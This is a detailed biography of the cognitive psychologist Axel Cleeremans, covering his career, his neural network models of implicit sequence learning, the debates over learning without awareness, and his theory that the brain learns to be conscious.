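# Axel Cleeremans: a professional biography, from implicit learning to consciousness research and questions about AI

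## Who is Axel Cleeremans, and how did the career unfold?

Axel Cleeremans (born in Brussels on 5 March 1962) is a Belgian cognitive psychologist who studies consciousness and learning without awareness. He is a research director of the F.R.S.-FNRS, the research fund of French-speaking Belgium, and a professor at the Université libre de Bruxelles (ULB), where he leads the Consciousness, Cognition & Computation group (CO3). He began with neural network models of how people learn sequences and later developed a theory that the brain has to learn to be conscious. Two European Research Council grants have supported his later work. In the article *Consciousness science* (2025), Cleeremans, Liad Mudrik and Anil Seth review the field and cite progress in artificial intelligence as one reason the field has become urgent.

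Implicit learning means picking up regularities without intending to and without being able to say what one has learned. Children, for example, speak their first language grammatically years before they can state a rule of its grammar. The second part of the definition is difficult for experimenters because someone who can't put a rule into words may still know something about it. Much of the argument in this field is about how to find out whether they do.

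A connectionist model, or neural network model, is a simulated network of simple units that learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections between them. Nobody writes a rule into the network, and what it learns is spread over many connection strengths, so no single part contains a statement of the rule. This makes it an attractive model of a person who performs well but cannot explain why.

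The other distinction is between two senses of "conscious". A driver who sees a red light can report it, reason about it and brake. Access consciousness is this availability of information for report, reasoning and control of action. Phenomenal experience is what it is like for the driver to see red. The two usually occur together, but an experimenter can record only the reports and the braking, and has to infer the experience from them.

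### From Brussels to Pittsburgh

Cleeremans was interested in unspoken knowledge before he built any networks. According to his curriculum vitae, *Vita* (2019), he took his first degree at ULB in 1986 with a thesis titled "Implicit and explicit knowledge in the control of complex systems: An exploratory study". In experiments of this kind, people learn to run a simulated system, such as a factory, and often run it better than they can describe it. G. Karnas supervised the thesis, and Paul Bertelson was one of the examiners. Bertelson headed ULB's experimental psychology laboratory for more than thirty years and had earlier worked in Cambridge with the British psychologist Donald Broadbent, whom Cleeremans visited at Oxford in 1987.

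Cleeremans held a research assistantship from the F.R.S.-FNRS, a Belgian research fund, in ULB's industrial psychology laboratory from October 1986 to August 1987, then a fellowship from the Belgian American Educational Foundation for 1987–1988. In October 1988 the F.R.S.-FNRS funded him again, this time for two years at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh.

The psychology writer Cody Kommers interviewed Cleeremans about the decision to go. In his description of the podcast episode, *Axel Cleeremans on Getting in on the…*, Kommers mentions that Cleeremans worked with two pioneers of artificial intelligence, Jay McClelland and Herb Simon. Simon's role was evidently informal, since Cleeremans doesn't name him as an adviser or examiner. On his homepage, Cleeremans recalls arriving at the university, seeing Andrew Carnegie's motto "My heart is in the work" on a ceiling, and "getting all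 anxious about finishing the Ph.D. I hadn't started yet".

He earned his master's degree in 1989, with Lynne Reder and McClelland as advisers, and his doctorate in 1991 with McClelland alone. McClelland was a leader of the parallel distributed processing movement, which brought neural networks back into psychology in the 1980s. Cleeremans's dissertation, "Mechanisms of implicit learning: A parallel distributed processing model of sequence acquisition", combined his interests in implicit learning and neural networks. Its examiners included the computer scientist David Touretzky and Arthur Reber, the psychologist who had introduced the term implicit learning in the 1960s.

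The connectionist work for which Cleeremans became known is therefore mainly doctoral work. He published the two best-known papers with McClelland in 1989 and 1991, and his 1993 book from MIT Press has the same main title as his dissertation. He then held a postdoctoral post at Carnegie Mellon, which began and ended within 1991. He stayed involved in modelling afterwards. He went twice to San Diego to work with Jeffrey Elman, another leading neural network researcher, consulted on an American project of Elman's in 1993–1994, and taught an introduction to connectionist models at ULB from 1996 to 2007.

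### A career at the research fund

Cleeremans returned to Brussels in 1991. According to CRCN's *About*, a history published by ULB's Center for Research in Cognition & Neurosciences itself, he returned as a research associate of the fund. But according to his own CV, which is more detailed and probably right, he first spent two years as a senior research assistant in the industrial psychology laboratory where he had started, and became a research associate in 1993. The fund promoted him to senior research associate in 2002 and to research director in 2006.

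These are research appointments, and teaching has been a smaller part of his career. Since 1995 he has held a part-time lectureship in the Faculty of Philosophy and Letters (not in psychology), where he has taught a course on the philosophy of cognitive science with a colleague.

In 2001 he defended a second dissertation, "Learning and consciousness: A graded, dynamic perspective", for the *agrégation de l'enseignement supérieur*, a Belgian qualification above the doctorate. Consciousness, until then a side topic in his work, became its main subject. The jury included his ULB colleague Daniel Holender, who had published a much-cited critique in 1986 of the evidence that people take in the meaning of words without awareness. Cleeremans then spent the 2001–2002 academic year at the University of Colorado at Boulder, visiting the neural network modeller Randall O'Reilly.

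Cleeremans took on administrative roles as he became more senior. He ran ULB's doctoral school in cognitive sciences from 2003 to 2007. When five research groups joined to form the Center for Research in Cognition & Neurosciences (CRCN) in 2012, he became its director. That year he also became vice-director of the ULB Neuroscience Institute, the larger body to which the centre belongs, and he took over the institute in 2017. He was also vice-dean for research in the psychology faculty from 2014, and he sat on Belgium's national advisory committee on bioethics until 2019.

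It is unclear whether Cleeremans still directs the CRCN or the Neuroscience Institute in 2026. His CV, updated in December 2019, lists the CRCN post as ending that year. Yet he appears as the centre's director in a 2020 interview, *The Center for Research in Cognition & Neurosciences*, and in Bial Foundation's *Axel Cleeremans*, a biography from his later presidency of the consciousness society. The centre's front page, CRCN's *News & Events*, also names him as current director, but it is weak evidence because the text is undated and promises a sleep laboratory for 2015. The evidence for the Neuroscience Institute is thinner. His directorship there was open-ended in 2019, and an undated speaker's biography, Silbersalz Festival's *Prof Axel Cleeremans*, describes him as presiding over it. His 2025 article with Mudrik and Seth lists both the centre and the institute as his affiliations, but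 doesn't show whether he ran them. His leadership of CO3 is not in doubt, since his homepage presents a laboratory team for 2023–2028.

### CO3

ULB set up a Cognitive Science Research Unit (in French, the *Séminaire de Recherche en Sciences Cognitives*) in 1993, and according to CRCN this is the unit now called CO3. In his CV, Cleeremans lists the Séminaire as his workplace until 2006 and CO3 from then on. A short biography in the *Advisory Board* of the Lifeboat Foundation, an American non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, describes him as head of the Cognitive Science Research Unit, president of the Belgian psychological association (so not before 2005) and still a senior research associate (so not after 2006). The name must therefore have changed in 2006 or very close to it. Cleeremans headed the unit from the start, according to some accounts, but this is less certain because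 the centre's history doesn't name a head for 1993.

CO3 started with implicit learning, and its members have since worked on voluntary action, gambling, hypnosis and placebo effects, visual awareness and eating behaviour. According to the university's research inventory, ULB's *Consciousness, Cognition & Computation Group*, the group runs behavioural experiments with healthy volunteers and brain-damaged patients and builds neural network models. It also uses three kinds of brain imaging: PET, which follows a radioactive tracer, functional MRI, which follows blood oxygen, and MEG, which picks up the magnetic fields of active neurons. A "babylab" extends the experiments to infants. A behavioural test can show that people have learned something they can't report, but it takes a model to show that a simple mechanism would be enough to produce that pattern.

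Information on the group's size is available only for a few points in time. An old ULB staff list has sixteen names, including Cleeremans's, and several of the people on it finished their doctorates in 2013 or 2014. In September 2022, after the second European grant, the group advertised two postdoctoral and two doctoral positions, according to CRCN's news list. The whole centre had a dozen professors, about ten postdoctoral researchers and some 35 doctoral students in 2020.

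By the end of 2019 Cleeremans had supervised 22 doctoral students to completion and taken on 16 postdoctoral fellows. The first doctoral student, Arnaud Destrebecqz, finished in 2000 with a thesis on how to measure implicit learning, joined the ULB faculty in 2005 and stayed with the group. Later theses covered amnesia, pathological gambling, virtual reality and the sense of agency, which is the feeling of causing one's own actions. Cleeremans also had a project with the ULB roboticist Marco Dorigo, funded for 2018–2023, on how a swarm of robots can organise its own chain of command. In the 2020 interview Cleeremans said one aim was a system that keeps working when somebody switches off key elements.

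### Societies, journals and prizes

Consciousness was a doubtful subject for an experimental psychologist in the early 1990s, and researchers who wanted to study it needed their own meetings and journals. Cleeremans spent a good deal of time providing them. He joined the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness (ASSC) in 1996, a year before its first listed president took office, and its board in 1999. He was the main organiser of its fourth annual meeting, in Brussels from 29 June to 2 July 2000.

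He later became president of the ASSC, but sources differ on the dates. His CV gives 2020–2021 and his homepage gives 2019–2021. The society's *Past Leadership* list names the philosopher Susanna Siegel for 2019 and Cleeremans for 2021, with a note for 2020 that the society postponed its election because of COVID. In the CV, he was already calling himself "elected" in December 2019, before the pandemic, so perhaps members had chosen him by then and his term was delayed by a year. The society's date, 2021, is the one to use for the presidency itself.

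Cleeremans dates his presidency of the European Society for Cognitive Psychology (ESCOP) to 2009–2011 on his homepage and 2009–2010 in his CV. The CV agrees with ESCOP's *Committee 2001-2010*, in which presidents serve for two calendar years and Cleeremans is on the committee from 2005.

Cleeremans was president of the Belgian Association for Psychological Sciences from 2005 to 2008. Brysbaert (2022), who succeeded him, confirms those dates in *The Belgian Association for Psychological Sciences*. The society had been an informal body that worked in Dutch and French until 2005, when, under Cleeremans's predecessor André Vandierendonck, it became a registered non-profit organisation, made English its official language and took its present name. Cleeremans was its first president under the new rules. He had also edited its journal, *Psychologica Belgica*, from 2000 to 2005. His CV lists him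 as secretary-general of the old society from 1996 to 1999, but Brysbaert names two other people as its secretaries for those years. The two sources may be referring to different offices.

He also raised and managed money for other people's work. From 2007 to 2011 he chaired a European research network on consciousness that spent about €500,000, and from 2012 to 2017 he coordinated a €2.5 million programme on conscious and unconscious learning, with partners in Ghent, Leuven, Louvain-la-Neuve, London and Sussex. Since 2012 he has sat on the scientific board of the Bial Foundation, a Portuguese funder, and since 2016 he has chaired the committee that organises its meetings. The foundation also helps fund his laboratory.

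He took on his largest editorial job in 2009, when he became field editor-in-chief of *Frontiers in Psychology*, an open-access journal with a very large board of editors. He published the main statement of his theory of consciousness there in 2011. He was also an associate editor of *Consciousness and Cognition* from 2009 to 2017.

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which funds long-running international research groups, appointed him to its programme on brain, mind and consciousness in 2015. His CV gives the term as 2015–2020, but it evidently continued, since CIFAR's *Axel Cleeremans* still listed him as a fellow of the programme in 2026. Mudrik and Seth are also members.

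The Royal Academy of Belgium elected Cleeremans a member in 2009, and the Association for Psychological Science, an American society, made him a fellow in 2010. France's Académie des sciences morales et politiques made him a corresponding member in 2023. In 2015 he won his most important Belgian prize, the Ernest-John Solvay prize for the human sciences, which the F.R.S.-FNRS awards every five years. In 2016 he shared the Evens Science Prize with Emilie Caspar, Julia Christensen and Patrick Haggard for experiments on how coercion changes the sense of agency. Caspar had just finished her doctorate under his supervision. He also held the Francqui Chair, a visiting professorship, at the University of Liège. Cleeremans dates it to 2014 and CIFAR dates it to 2013, perhaps because it ran over the 2013–2014 academic year.

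### The edited volumes

Cleeremans has edited or co-edited four books, whose subjects follow the course of his career. *Implicit Learning and Consciousness* (2002), co-edited with the cognitive scientist Robert French, aimed to connect two literatures that had developed separately. Its subtitle, "an empirical, philosophical and computational consensus in the making", was optimistic, since the field still disagreed about whether unconscious learning existed. The forty-page opening chapter, by Cleeremans and the Spanish psychologist Luis Jiménez, has the same subtitle as Cleeremans's 2001 dissertation, "A graded, dynamic perspective".

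Cleeremans was the sole editor of *The Unity of Consciousness* (2003), which grew out of the Brussels meeting of 2000. The book is about why experience seems to be one whole when the brain handles colour, shape, sound and movement in different places. Its subtitle, "Binding, Integration, and Dissociation", refers to how these parts might combine and also to cases in which they separate.

Cleeremans, the philosopher Tim Bayne and Patrick Wilken, a former executive director of the ASSC, edited *The Oxford Companion to Consciousness* (2009), a single reference work for a scattered field.

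*Implicit Learning: Fifty Years On* (2019) returns to Cleeremans's early subject and reviews research since Reber published his first experiments on it in 1967. Cleeremans edited the book with Viktor Allakhverdov and Maria Kuvaldina. He and Allakhverdov had organised a colloquium on implicit learning in St Petersburg in 2014. He also wrote a book in French, *À la recherche de la conscience* (2022), with the Liège psychologist Marc Richelle. It had been under contract since at least 2019, as had *Being Virtual*, a book for Oxford University Press.

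## What did the research on learning without awareness find?

In Arthur Reber's first experiments on implicit learning, in 1967, people studied strings of letters that looked random but followed a hidden grammar. Afterwards they could tell new grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones better than chance, although they couldn't state the rules. Over the next two decades, psychologists collected more such demonstrations, but few proposed a mechanism. At Carnegie Mellon, Cleeremans looked for one in neural networks. With McClelland and the computer scientist David Servan-Schreiber, he tested whether a very simple network could learn Reber's grammar from examples alone.

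### A network that predicts the next letter

An ordinary network has difficulty with sequences because it turns one input into one output and keeps no trace of what came before. The modeller can present several items at once, but must then decide in advance how many. In *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989) instead used the simple recurrent network, which Jeffrey Elman had just introduced. This network receives one item at a time, together with a copy of its own previous internal state.

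The network has a layer of input units, a layer of hidden units and a layer of output units. When a letter arrives, it switches on one input unit. A separate set of "context units" holds a copy of the activity that the hidden units had one step earlier. The letter and the copy together produce a new pattern on the hidden units, and this pattern produces a prediction of the next letter on the output units. In symbols:

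h(t) = f(U·x(t) + W·h(t − 1))

y(t) = f(V·h(t))

Here x(t) is the current letter, h(t) is the pattern on the hidden units, h(t − 1) is the pattern copied from the previous step, and y(t) is the prediction. U, W and V are sets of connection strengths, and f squeezes each unit's total input into the range from 0 to 1. When the next letter arrives, the learning procedure compares it with the prediction and adjusts U, W and V slightly to reduce the error. The procedure needs no record of the sequence beyond the current step. But h(t − 1) depended on h(t − 2), so traces of older letters can survive in the copy if they help with the prediction.

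The grammar works like a map of one-way streets. A string starts at one junction and collects a letter from each street it takes until it reaches the exit. Each of the five letters belongs to two different streets, so the current letter alone doesn't reveal the position on the map. *Graded State Machines*, a longer companion article by Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), gives the example BTXXVV, where B only marks the beginning.

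| Letter just presented | Legal next letters |
|---|---|
| B | T or P |
| T | S or X |
| First X | S or X |
| Second X | T or V |
| First V | P or V |
| Second V | none (the string ends) |

At the first X, the context units hold the pattern that formed after T, and at the second X, they hold the one that formed after the first X. The input letter is the same both times, but the hidden units receive a different total input, so the prediction can change from "S or X" to "T or V". Without the copy, the network would predict all four letters each time.

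The 1989 network had only three hidden units. Cleeremans and colleagues trained it on 60,000 strings of 3 to 30 letters, seven on average, and counted a letter as predicted if the activity of its output unit exceeded 0.3. The two legal letters were equally likely to come next, so the ideal value was 0.5. They then tested the network on 70,000 random strings, of which 0.3% obeyed the grammar. It accepted all of those and rejected the rest. It also accepted all 20,000 strings generated from the grammar, and it predicted correctly at every step of strings more than 100 letters long, over three times as long as any it was trained on.

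The network learned in stages. At first its hidden patterns changed so much from moment to moment that the copy of them was useless, and the network learned only which letters could ever follow which. Once the patterns settled, the copy began to identify the previous letter, and the network could tell the two occurrences of a letter apart. Finally, small differences in the copy began to carry information about still earlier letters.

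When Cleeremans and colleagues sorted the patterns of activity in the network's hidden units by similarity, the patterns fell into groups that matched the junctions of the grammar. But networks with more hidden units passed the same tests without forming such clear groups. Behaviour that fits a grammar perfectly is therefore poor evidence that a network, or one of Reber's human subjects, represents the grammar internally.

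The network also had a weakness: it kept a piece of information only if it was of some use at each step until it was needed. In "The dogs that chased the cat are playful", the verb depends on a noun several words back. Cleeremans and colleagues built a grammar with the same feature, in which the last letter depended on the first and the middle part was identical in both cases. After 2.4 million letters of training, a network with 15 hidden units still couldn't choose between the two possible endings. They then made some paths through the middle slightly more likely after one first letter than after the other. With this change, the network predicted the last letter correctly 66.9% of the time, chose the wrong one 11.3% of the time and was undecided in the rest, but its accuracy fell to chance when seven letters intervened.

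### Sixty thousand key presses

A network that learns a grammar may still be a bad model of people. To test this, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), in *Learning the Structure of Event Sequences*, used reaction times to track what people expected at every moment. Six staff members and students at Carnegie Mellon watched a dot appear at one of six positions on a screen and pressed the matching key as fast as they could. Each did this 60,000 times over 20 sessions. The experimenters told them the study was about practice and motor performance.

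In fact a grammar determined the positions, except that on 15% of trials a random position replaced the correct one. This noise made it hard to memorise the sequence or work it out deliberately. It also let any position appear at any point, so the experimenters could measure how much people slowed down when a position broke the grammar.

Everyone got faster with practice, and the gap between response times to legal and illegal positions widened. To see how far back in the sequence people were sensitive to, Cleeremans and McClelland compared stretches that differed only in an early item. People came to respond differently depending on the item three steps back. In these comparisons, they responded to legal positions about 11 milliseconds faster than to illegal ones over the first eight sessions, and 23 milliseconds faster over the last eight. The item four steps back had no detectable effect.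 In a second experiment, with six new people, the legal ending depended on an item separated from it by three irrelevant ones. Responses to legal and illegal endings took 385 and 388 milliseconds, a difference well within chance.

The plain network accounted for less than half of the variance in people's responses because it followed the sequence too closely and left out other factors that affect key presses, such as people's tendency to be faster when they repeat a response they have just made. Cleeremans and McClelland therefore changed the network so that recent responses stayed partly active for a while and each learning step included a boost that soon faded. The augmented network explained about 81% of the variance late in training, after a correction for unreliability in the human data.

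That figure needs some care, because the two additions came from inspecting the same data and the experimenters set the learning rates by trial and error. The network also showed the same limit as people, with sensitivity to three earlier items and almost none to four, which is more persuasive. Working in another laboratory, Asher Cohen, Richard Ivry and Steven Keele had found that people who had to count tones at the same time could learn simple sequences but not ones in which every item was ambiguous, and they suggested that there might be two learning mechanisms. A single network with random noise added produced much the same pattern, so the result doesn't require two mechanisms.

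Cleeremans's 1993 book, *Mechanisms of Implicit Learning*, combined the simulations and the reaction time work into one account of sequence learning. It also addressed a question the 1991 article had left open, whether people have the same trouble with distant dependencies as the network. Cleeremans compared sequences whose middle parts were identical with sequences whose middle parts differed slightly in probability. The network could learn the dependency only when the middle parts differed, but this made no difference for people. In a follow-up experiment, people could learn either through gradual training or from the full material from the start, while the network needed gradual training. The simple recurrent network is therefore a good model of how people absorb short-range structure, but it is wrong about at least some longer dependencies. *TRACX* presents a rival network that extracts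 recurring chunks, and it matches the way people divide a sequence into parts better than the simple recurrent network does.

### Was the learning really unconscious?

These results don't settle whether the subjects were unaware of what they had learned. Cleeremans and McClelland interviewed the six subjects in their first experiment afterwards. All had noticed some short alternations, and five could say where two of them occurred, but they thought the rest was random. They had occasionally tried to use the patterns and found that doing so made them slower and less accurate. After training, subjects in the second experiment had to predict the next position. They were right on 23% to 26% of legal trials, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Cleeremans and McClelland accepted that this showed some explicit knowledge, but regarded that knowledge as a side effect that played no significant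 part in the learning.

David Shanks and Mark St. John criticised this kind of reasoning in 1994. They argued that an awareness test must measure the knowledge people actually use. Someone who has consciously memorised a few fragments of a sequence may know enough to respond faster, but will fail a question about the sequence's rules. The test must also be sensitive enough to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge, and an interview may not be, because people may leave out anything they aren't confident about. Shanks and St. John found almost no study that met both standards, and concluded that awareness systematically accompanies human learning.

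Researchers who accepted the criticism turned to tests in which people must predict the next item or pick out familiar fragments. People who had learned a sequence usually did well on these, which seemed to be evidence against implicit learning. But a person can also guess correctly using unconscious knowledge, so researchers who use a sensitive test may mistake that knowledge for conscious knowledge. If the test is too weak, they may miss knowledge that is conscious.

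In 2001 Arnaud Destrebecqz and Cleeremans tried to get round this with a method the memory researcher Larry Jacoby had devised. The experimenter asks people to use their knowledge and then to avoid using it, instead of asking them what they know. People have control over the knowledge if they can do both, but not if the learned material keeps coming out when they are trying to suppress it.

Twenty-four ULB students responded to dots at four positions for 1,440 trials. The dots followed a repeating sequence of 12 positions, and predicting the next position required knowing the last two. For half of the students, each dot appeared 250 milliseconds after the previous response. For the others it appeared immediately, which was meant to leave no time for conscious preparation. Both groups learned the sequence. When a different one replaced it for a single block, responses slowed by 100 milliseconds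 in the group with the pause and by 68 milliseconds in the group without.

The students were then told that there had been a sequence and asked to produce 96 key presses that resembled it as closely as possible. Both groups included more three-item chunks of the sequence than expected by chance. Next they had to produce 96 key presses that avoided it. Those who had trained with the pause succeeded, producing on average 30.4 chunks from their own sequence and 31.8 from one they hadn't trained on. Those who had trained without the pause still produced more chunks from their own sequence (37.7) than from the other (31.6). They also couldn't tell old fragments from new ones in a recognition test. Destrebecqz and Cleeremans concluded that this group had learned unconsciously, and suggested that its memory traces were too weak for awareness, an idea that became central to Cleeremans's theory of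 consciousness.

This was much better evidence than an interview could provide, and Curran (2001) called it compelling in *Implicit learning revealed by the method of opposition*. But each group had only 12 students, and the difference between 37.7 and 31.6 was barely significant on a one-tailed test. The failure to recognise old fragments is also a null result from 12 people, and small samples often miss small effects.

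Leonora Wilkinson and Shanks repeated the study in 2004 with a different result. Their participants trained without a pause, yet they produced more of the sequence when trying to than when trying to avoid it, and they could keep it down to the baseline level. Wilkinson and Shanks suspected that the original experiment was too small to detect this control. Elisabeth Norman, Mark Price and Simon Duff found the same pattern in 2006. These failures to replicate weren't decisive either. Fu, Fu and Dienes (2007) point out in *Implicit sequence learning and conscious awareness* that even if the effect was as large as first reported, the 2004 experiment had about a one in five chance of missing it, and the 2006 experiment one in four.

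Fu and colleagues also noticed that Wilkinson and Shanks had paid people for good performance on the final test and that Destrebecqz and Cleeremans hadn't. They trained 56 students without a pause and offered half of them a bonus before the test. The students who weren't offered a bonus kept producing the sequence when they were trying to avoid it, as in the 2001 study. Those who were offered one could suppress it, as in the 2004 study. But both groups had some control, so this experiment reproduced only part of the 2001 result.

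The rest reappeared in another of their experiments, in which everyone could earn a bonus and the dots followed the sequence 87.5% of the time. After six blocks of training, people produced as much of the sequence when trying to avoid it as when trying to produce it. After 15 blocks, they could suppress it. This fits Cleeremans's view that early, weak knowledge can affect behaviour before a person can control it, and counts against theories in which knowledge starts out conscious and later becomes automatic.

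Shanks and his collaborators proposed another explanation for such results, in which a single sense of familiarity drives both the key presses and the judgements about them, with separate random errors in each. On some trials a person would then produce a legal item and wrongly judge it to be new, which looks like unconscious knowledge but doesn't require a separate unconscious system. Fu and colleagues think this explanation is closer to Cleeremans's position than it seems, because he too assumes one system whose contents vary in quality.

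It also matters which knowledge is supposed to be unconscious. Asking people to produce or avoid a sequence tests whether they know that a particular item fits, but not whether they know why. Native speakers can reject an ungrammatical sentence with full confidence without knowing which rule it breaks. Similarly, people who succeed in avoiding a sequence may have no conscious knowledge of its structure.

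Opinion on whether people can learn without awareness has moved towards Cleeremans. Barth, Stahl and Haider (2025), in *How Implicit Sequence Learning and Explicit Sequence Knowledge Are Expressed*, describe sequence learning in reaction time tasks as one of the few kinds of learning that researchers agree can happen without awareness. The 2001 experiment is weaker support for that view than it first seemed, because its result depends on how long people train and how hard they try on the test.

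### Words about old age and walking speed

Cleeremans was more sceptical about a bolder claim from social psychology. In 1996 John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows reported that students who had rearranged sentences containing words associated with old age, such as "wrinkle", then walked down the corridor more slowly than other students. The students apparently didn't realise the words had affected them. The experiment became a standard example of unconscious influence on behaviour.

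Stéphane Doyen, Olivier Klein, Cora-Lise Pichon and Cleeremans published two attempts to repeat it in 2012. In the first, they timed 120 students with infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch, and the words made no difference to walking speed. In the second, with 50 students and ten experimenters, they led half of the experimenters to expect slower walking after the old-age words and the other half to expect faster walking. The words slowed students down only when the experimenter expected it. The sensors picked up the slowing, so the experimenters must have influenced the students in some way, rather than just misreading a stopwatch.

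Doyen and his co-authors thought that the words and the experimenter's behaviour worked together, and they didn't conclude that such priming is imaginary. Students' answers to questions afterwards suggested that some of them had noticed the theme of the words. The second experiment, with 50 people divided among four conditions, is too small to show much about how the two influences combine.

Bargh replied in a sharply worded blog post that March. He wrote that the experimenter in his study hadn't known which students had received the old-age words, so expectations couldn't have produced the effect. He also objected that the instructions in Brussels had drawn attention to walking, which might have cancelled an automatic influence. The first point is a good answer to the suggestion that expectations explain the 1996 result, but it doesn't explain why the larger experiment with automatic timing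 found no effect. The second might, but an effect that disappears when people think about walking would be much more fragile than the textbook example implied.

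## How did the work turn into a theory of consciousness?

Cleeremans and Jiménez (2001) developed the idea that some memory traces are too weak for awareness into a general account in *Implicit learning and consciousness*, which appeared in print the following year. They use "representation" for a pattern of activity across many units, in a brain or in a network. Patterns vary in strength (how many units take part and how active they are), stability (how long the pattern lasts) and distinctiveness (how little it overlaps with the patterns for similar things). They call these three properties together the quality of a representation. In their account, learning gradually raises this quality, and awareness depends on how high it is.

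When someone starts learning to type, the patterns are weak. They can nudge the fingers in the right direction, but the learner can't control them, because on this account people can only control a state they can tell apart from others. With practice the patterns become strong enough to produce a response by themselves, but not yet reliably, and at this stage control is most useful and awareness is greatest. After years of typing, the patterns are so strong that the typist has trouble holding them back, and can attend to them but seldom does. Awareness therefore grows with practice and later fades, while performance keeps improving.

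A single learning process produces all of these stages. *The Emergence of Explicit Knowledge in a Serial Reaction Time Task* (2017) lists the account among "single-system" views, which are simpler than their rivals because they need no extra mechanism to make unconscious knowledge conscious.

### What quality leaves out

In 2001, Cleeremans and Jiménez already called quality necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. They suggested that the other requirements were attention and the sharing of information across the brain. Cleeremans changed his view of these other requirements in the following years.

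Cleeremans (2011) gives two reasons for looking beyond quality. The first is that people sometimes fail to experience strong stimuli. In blindsight, patients with damage to the visual cortex can locate objects that they say they don't see, and healthy people overlook large changes in a picture when their attention is elsewhere. The second is that a trained neural network may hold a strong, stable pattern that works as a face detector, but the pattern only drives the network's response. Andy Clark and Annette Karmiloff-Smith described this in 1993 as knowledge in the system that isn't knowledge for the system. The 1989 network that learned Reber's grammar is an example, since no part of it registered that it had learned anything.

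Cleeremans therefore turned to higher-order theories, in which a mental state is conscious because the system represents itself as being in that state. The philosopher David Rosenthal had developed the best-known one. These theories require metarepresentations, which are a system's representations of its own representations. Cleeremans added that the brain has to learn them. In *Consciousness* (2008), he named this the radical plasticity thesis, which holds that a system has conscious experience if and only if it has learned about its own representations of the world. The 2011 version adds that these representations must have acquired value for the system.

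He explains both conditions with a thermostat. It responds to temperature, but it doesn't know that it does, and no temperature matters to it. A thermostat that announced its readings still wouldn't be conscious, because its designer would only have attached a reporting device. A thermostat would come closer if it had learned to prefer some temperatures to others.

The proposed mechanism uses two networks:

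1. A task network learns to turn inputs into responses.
2. An observing network takes the internal activity of the task network as its own input.
3. The observing network learns to judge that activity, for example whether the response is likely to be right.
4. The judgement becomes available for other uses, such as a report or a bet, so the system as a whole can act on the fact that it knows something.

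All of this learning is unconscious. Cleeremans uses hallucination to illustrate what the observing network adds. If something other than the input activates the task network's internal pattern for the digit 9, the network responds "9" as if it had received a 9. An observing network that has learned which internal patterns go with which inputs can detect that the input is missing.

### Networks that bet on their own answers

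In *Know thyself* (2010), Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans built such networks and compared them with people. The human data came from Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey, who in 2007 had asked people to bet high or low on each of their answers. Someone who knows when they are right should bet high on right answers and low on wrong ones. Someone who answers well but bets badly is apparently unaware of what they know.

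In two of the three simulations, the task network had to reproduce its input on its output units. Comparison units subtracted each output from the matching input, so large differences meant that the task network had represented the input badly. The observing network learned to use these differences to place bets.

For the blindsight simulation, Pasquali and colleagues trained 15 networks to recognise stimulus positions, then tested them on the same patterns and on versions with added noise. They compared the results with those of GY, a blindsight patient. For the grammar simulation, they first trained the observing network to bet on random patterns, so that it could later judge letter strings it had never bet on. They trained the task network briefly to represent people who had only memorised strings, and for a long time to represent people who had heard the rules.

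| Condition | Human answers correct | Human bets good | Network answers correct | Network bets good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blindsight, faint stimuli | 74% | 32% | 78.5% | 48.5% |
| Blindsight, clear stimuli | 90% | 80% | 80% | 66% |
| Grammar, rules unknown | 80.5% | 49% | 72% | 56% |
| Grammar, rules known | 73% | 73% | 98% | 65% |

Pasquali and colleagues call this a good fit, and the simulation does match the broad pattern, in which answers can be well above chance while bets are close to it. But the share of good bets depends both on whether high bets go with right answers and on how willing the bettor is to bet high. With faint stimuli, GY bet high on 16% of right answers and 23% of wrong ones, so his high bets were no sign that he was right. That is the most striking thing about GY, and the simulation does not reproduce it. The networks bet high on 37% of right answers and 9% of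 wrong ones. Their bets still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as with clear stimuli (63% and 23%), and the noise mainly made them bet high less often.

Caution is also a problem when the method is used with people, because those who dislike losing may bet low on something they saw. Fleming and Dolan (2010), in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, changed the size of the bets and found that people's betting changed even when the stimuli were just as visible.

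The third simulation used a card game in which people learn to pick the better decks before they learn to bet well. The observing network took its input directly from the task network's hidden units, without comparison units. Its betting improved after the choice of decks did, with a long delay when it learned slowly and a short one when it learned fast. Fast learning represented people whom the experimenters had regularly questioned about their strategy.

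In the 2011 article, Cleeremans uses a similar design to show how a system might come to know that it knows. A task network learned to recognise the digits 0 to 9, while an observing network with 100 hidden units learned to bet on its answers. At first the observing network did well by always betting low, because the task network was nearly always wrong. As the task network improved, this strategy stopped working, and after about 40 rounds of training the bets were no better than chance (50%), although the answers were well above their chance level of 10%. From then on both improved together. Cleeremans interprets this as a shift from unconscious to conscious processing, but only the relation between the answers and the bets changed. Pasquali and colleagues say that their own networks aren't conscious in any sense.

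### From radical plasticity to SOMA

Cleeremans's first European Research Council Advanced Grant, a large award for established researchers, paid for the next stage, a project called RADICAL. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, lists it under the 2013 call with a budget of €2,286,316 and 20 planned experiments. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, the team carried out about that many, and by the end of the project the theory had a new name, the self-organizing metarepresentational account (SOMA).

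Cleeremans, Achoui and colleagues (2019) gave the full statement of the theory in *Learning to be conscious*, a preprint that *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published in 2020. The paper starts from three assumptions: neural activity is unconscious in itself, processing builds up gradually and takes time, and the brain learns constantly, whether or not the person intends to learn. It keeps quality of representation as a necessary condition for consciousness and adds an account of how the brain acquires its metarepresentations, through three connected loops of prediction.

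In the inner loop, the brain learns to predict how activity in one region affects activity in another. Suppose neuron A regularly makes neuron B fire. The connection between them stores this information, but no neuron's activity represents it. If a third neuron, C, comes to represent the link, other systems can use the information. Cleeremans had given the example in 2011 of a motor planning area that becomes active before the area that drives the muscles. Once the brain has learned this regularity, a person experiences the early activity as an intention to move.

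In the perception-action loop, people learn what their actions do to objects. In the self-other loop, a child who tries to predict what other people will do has to build a model of their hidden mental states, and can then apply this model to itself. Cleeremans and colleagues think the inner loop depends on the other two, so a brain that never interacted with the world or with other agents wouldn't learn to be conscious.

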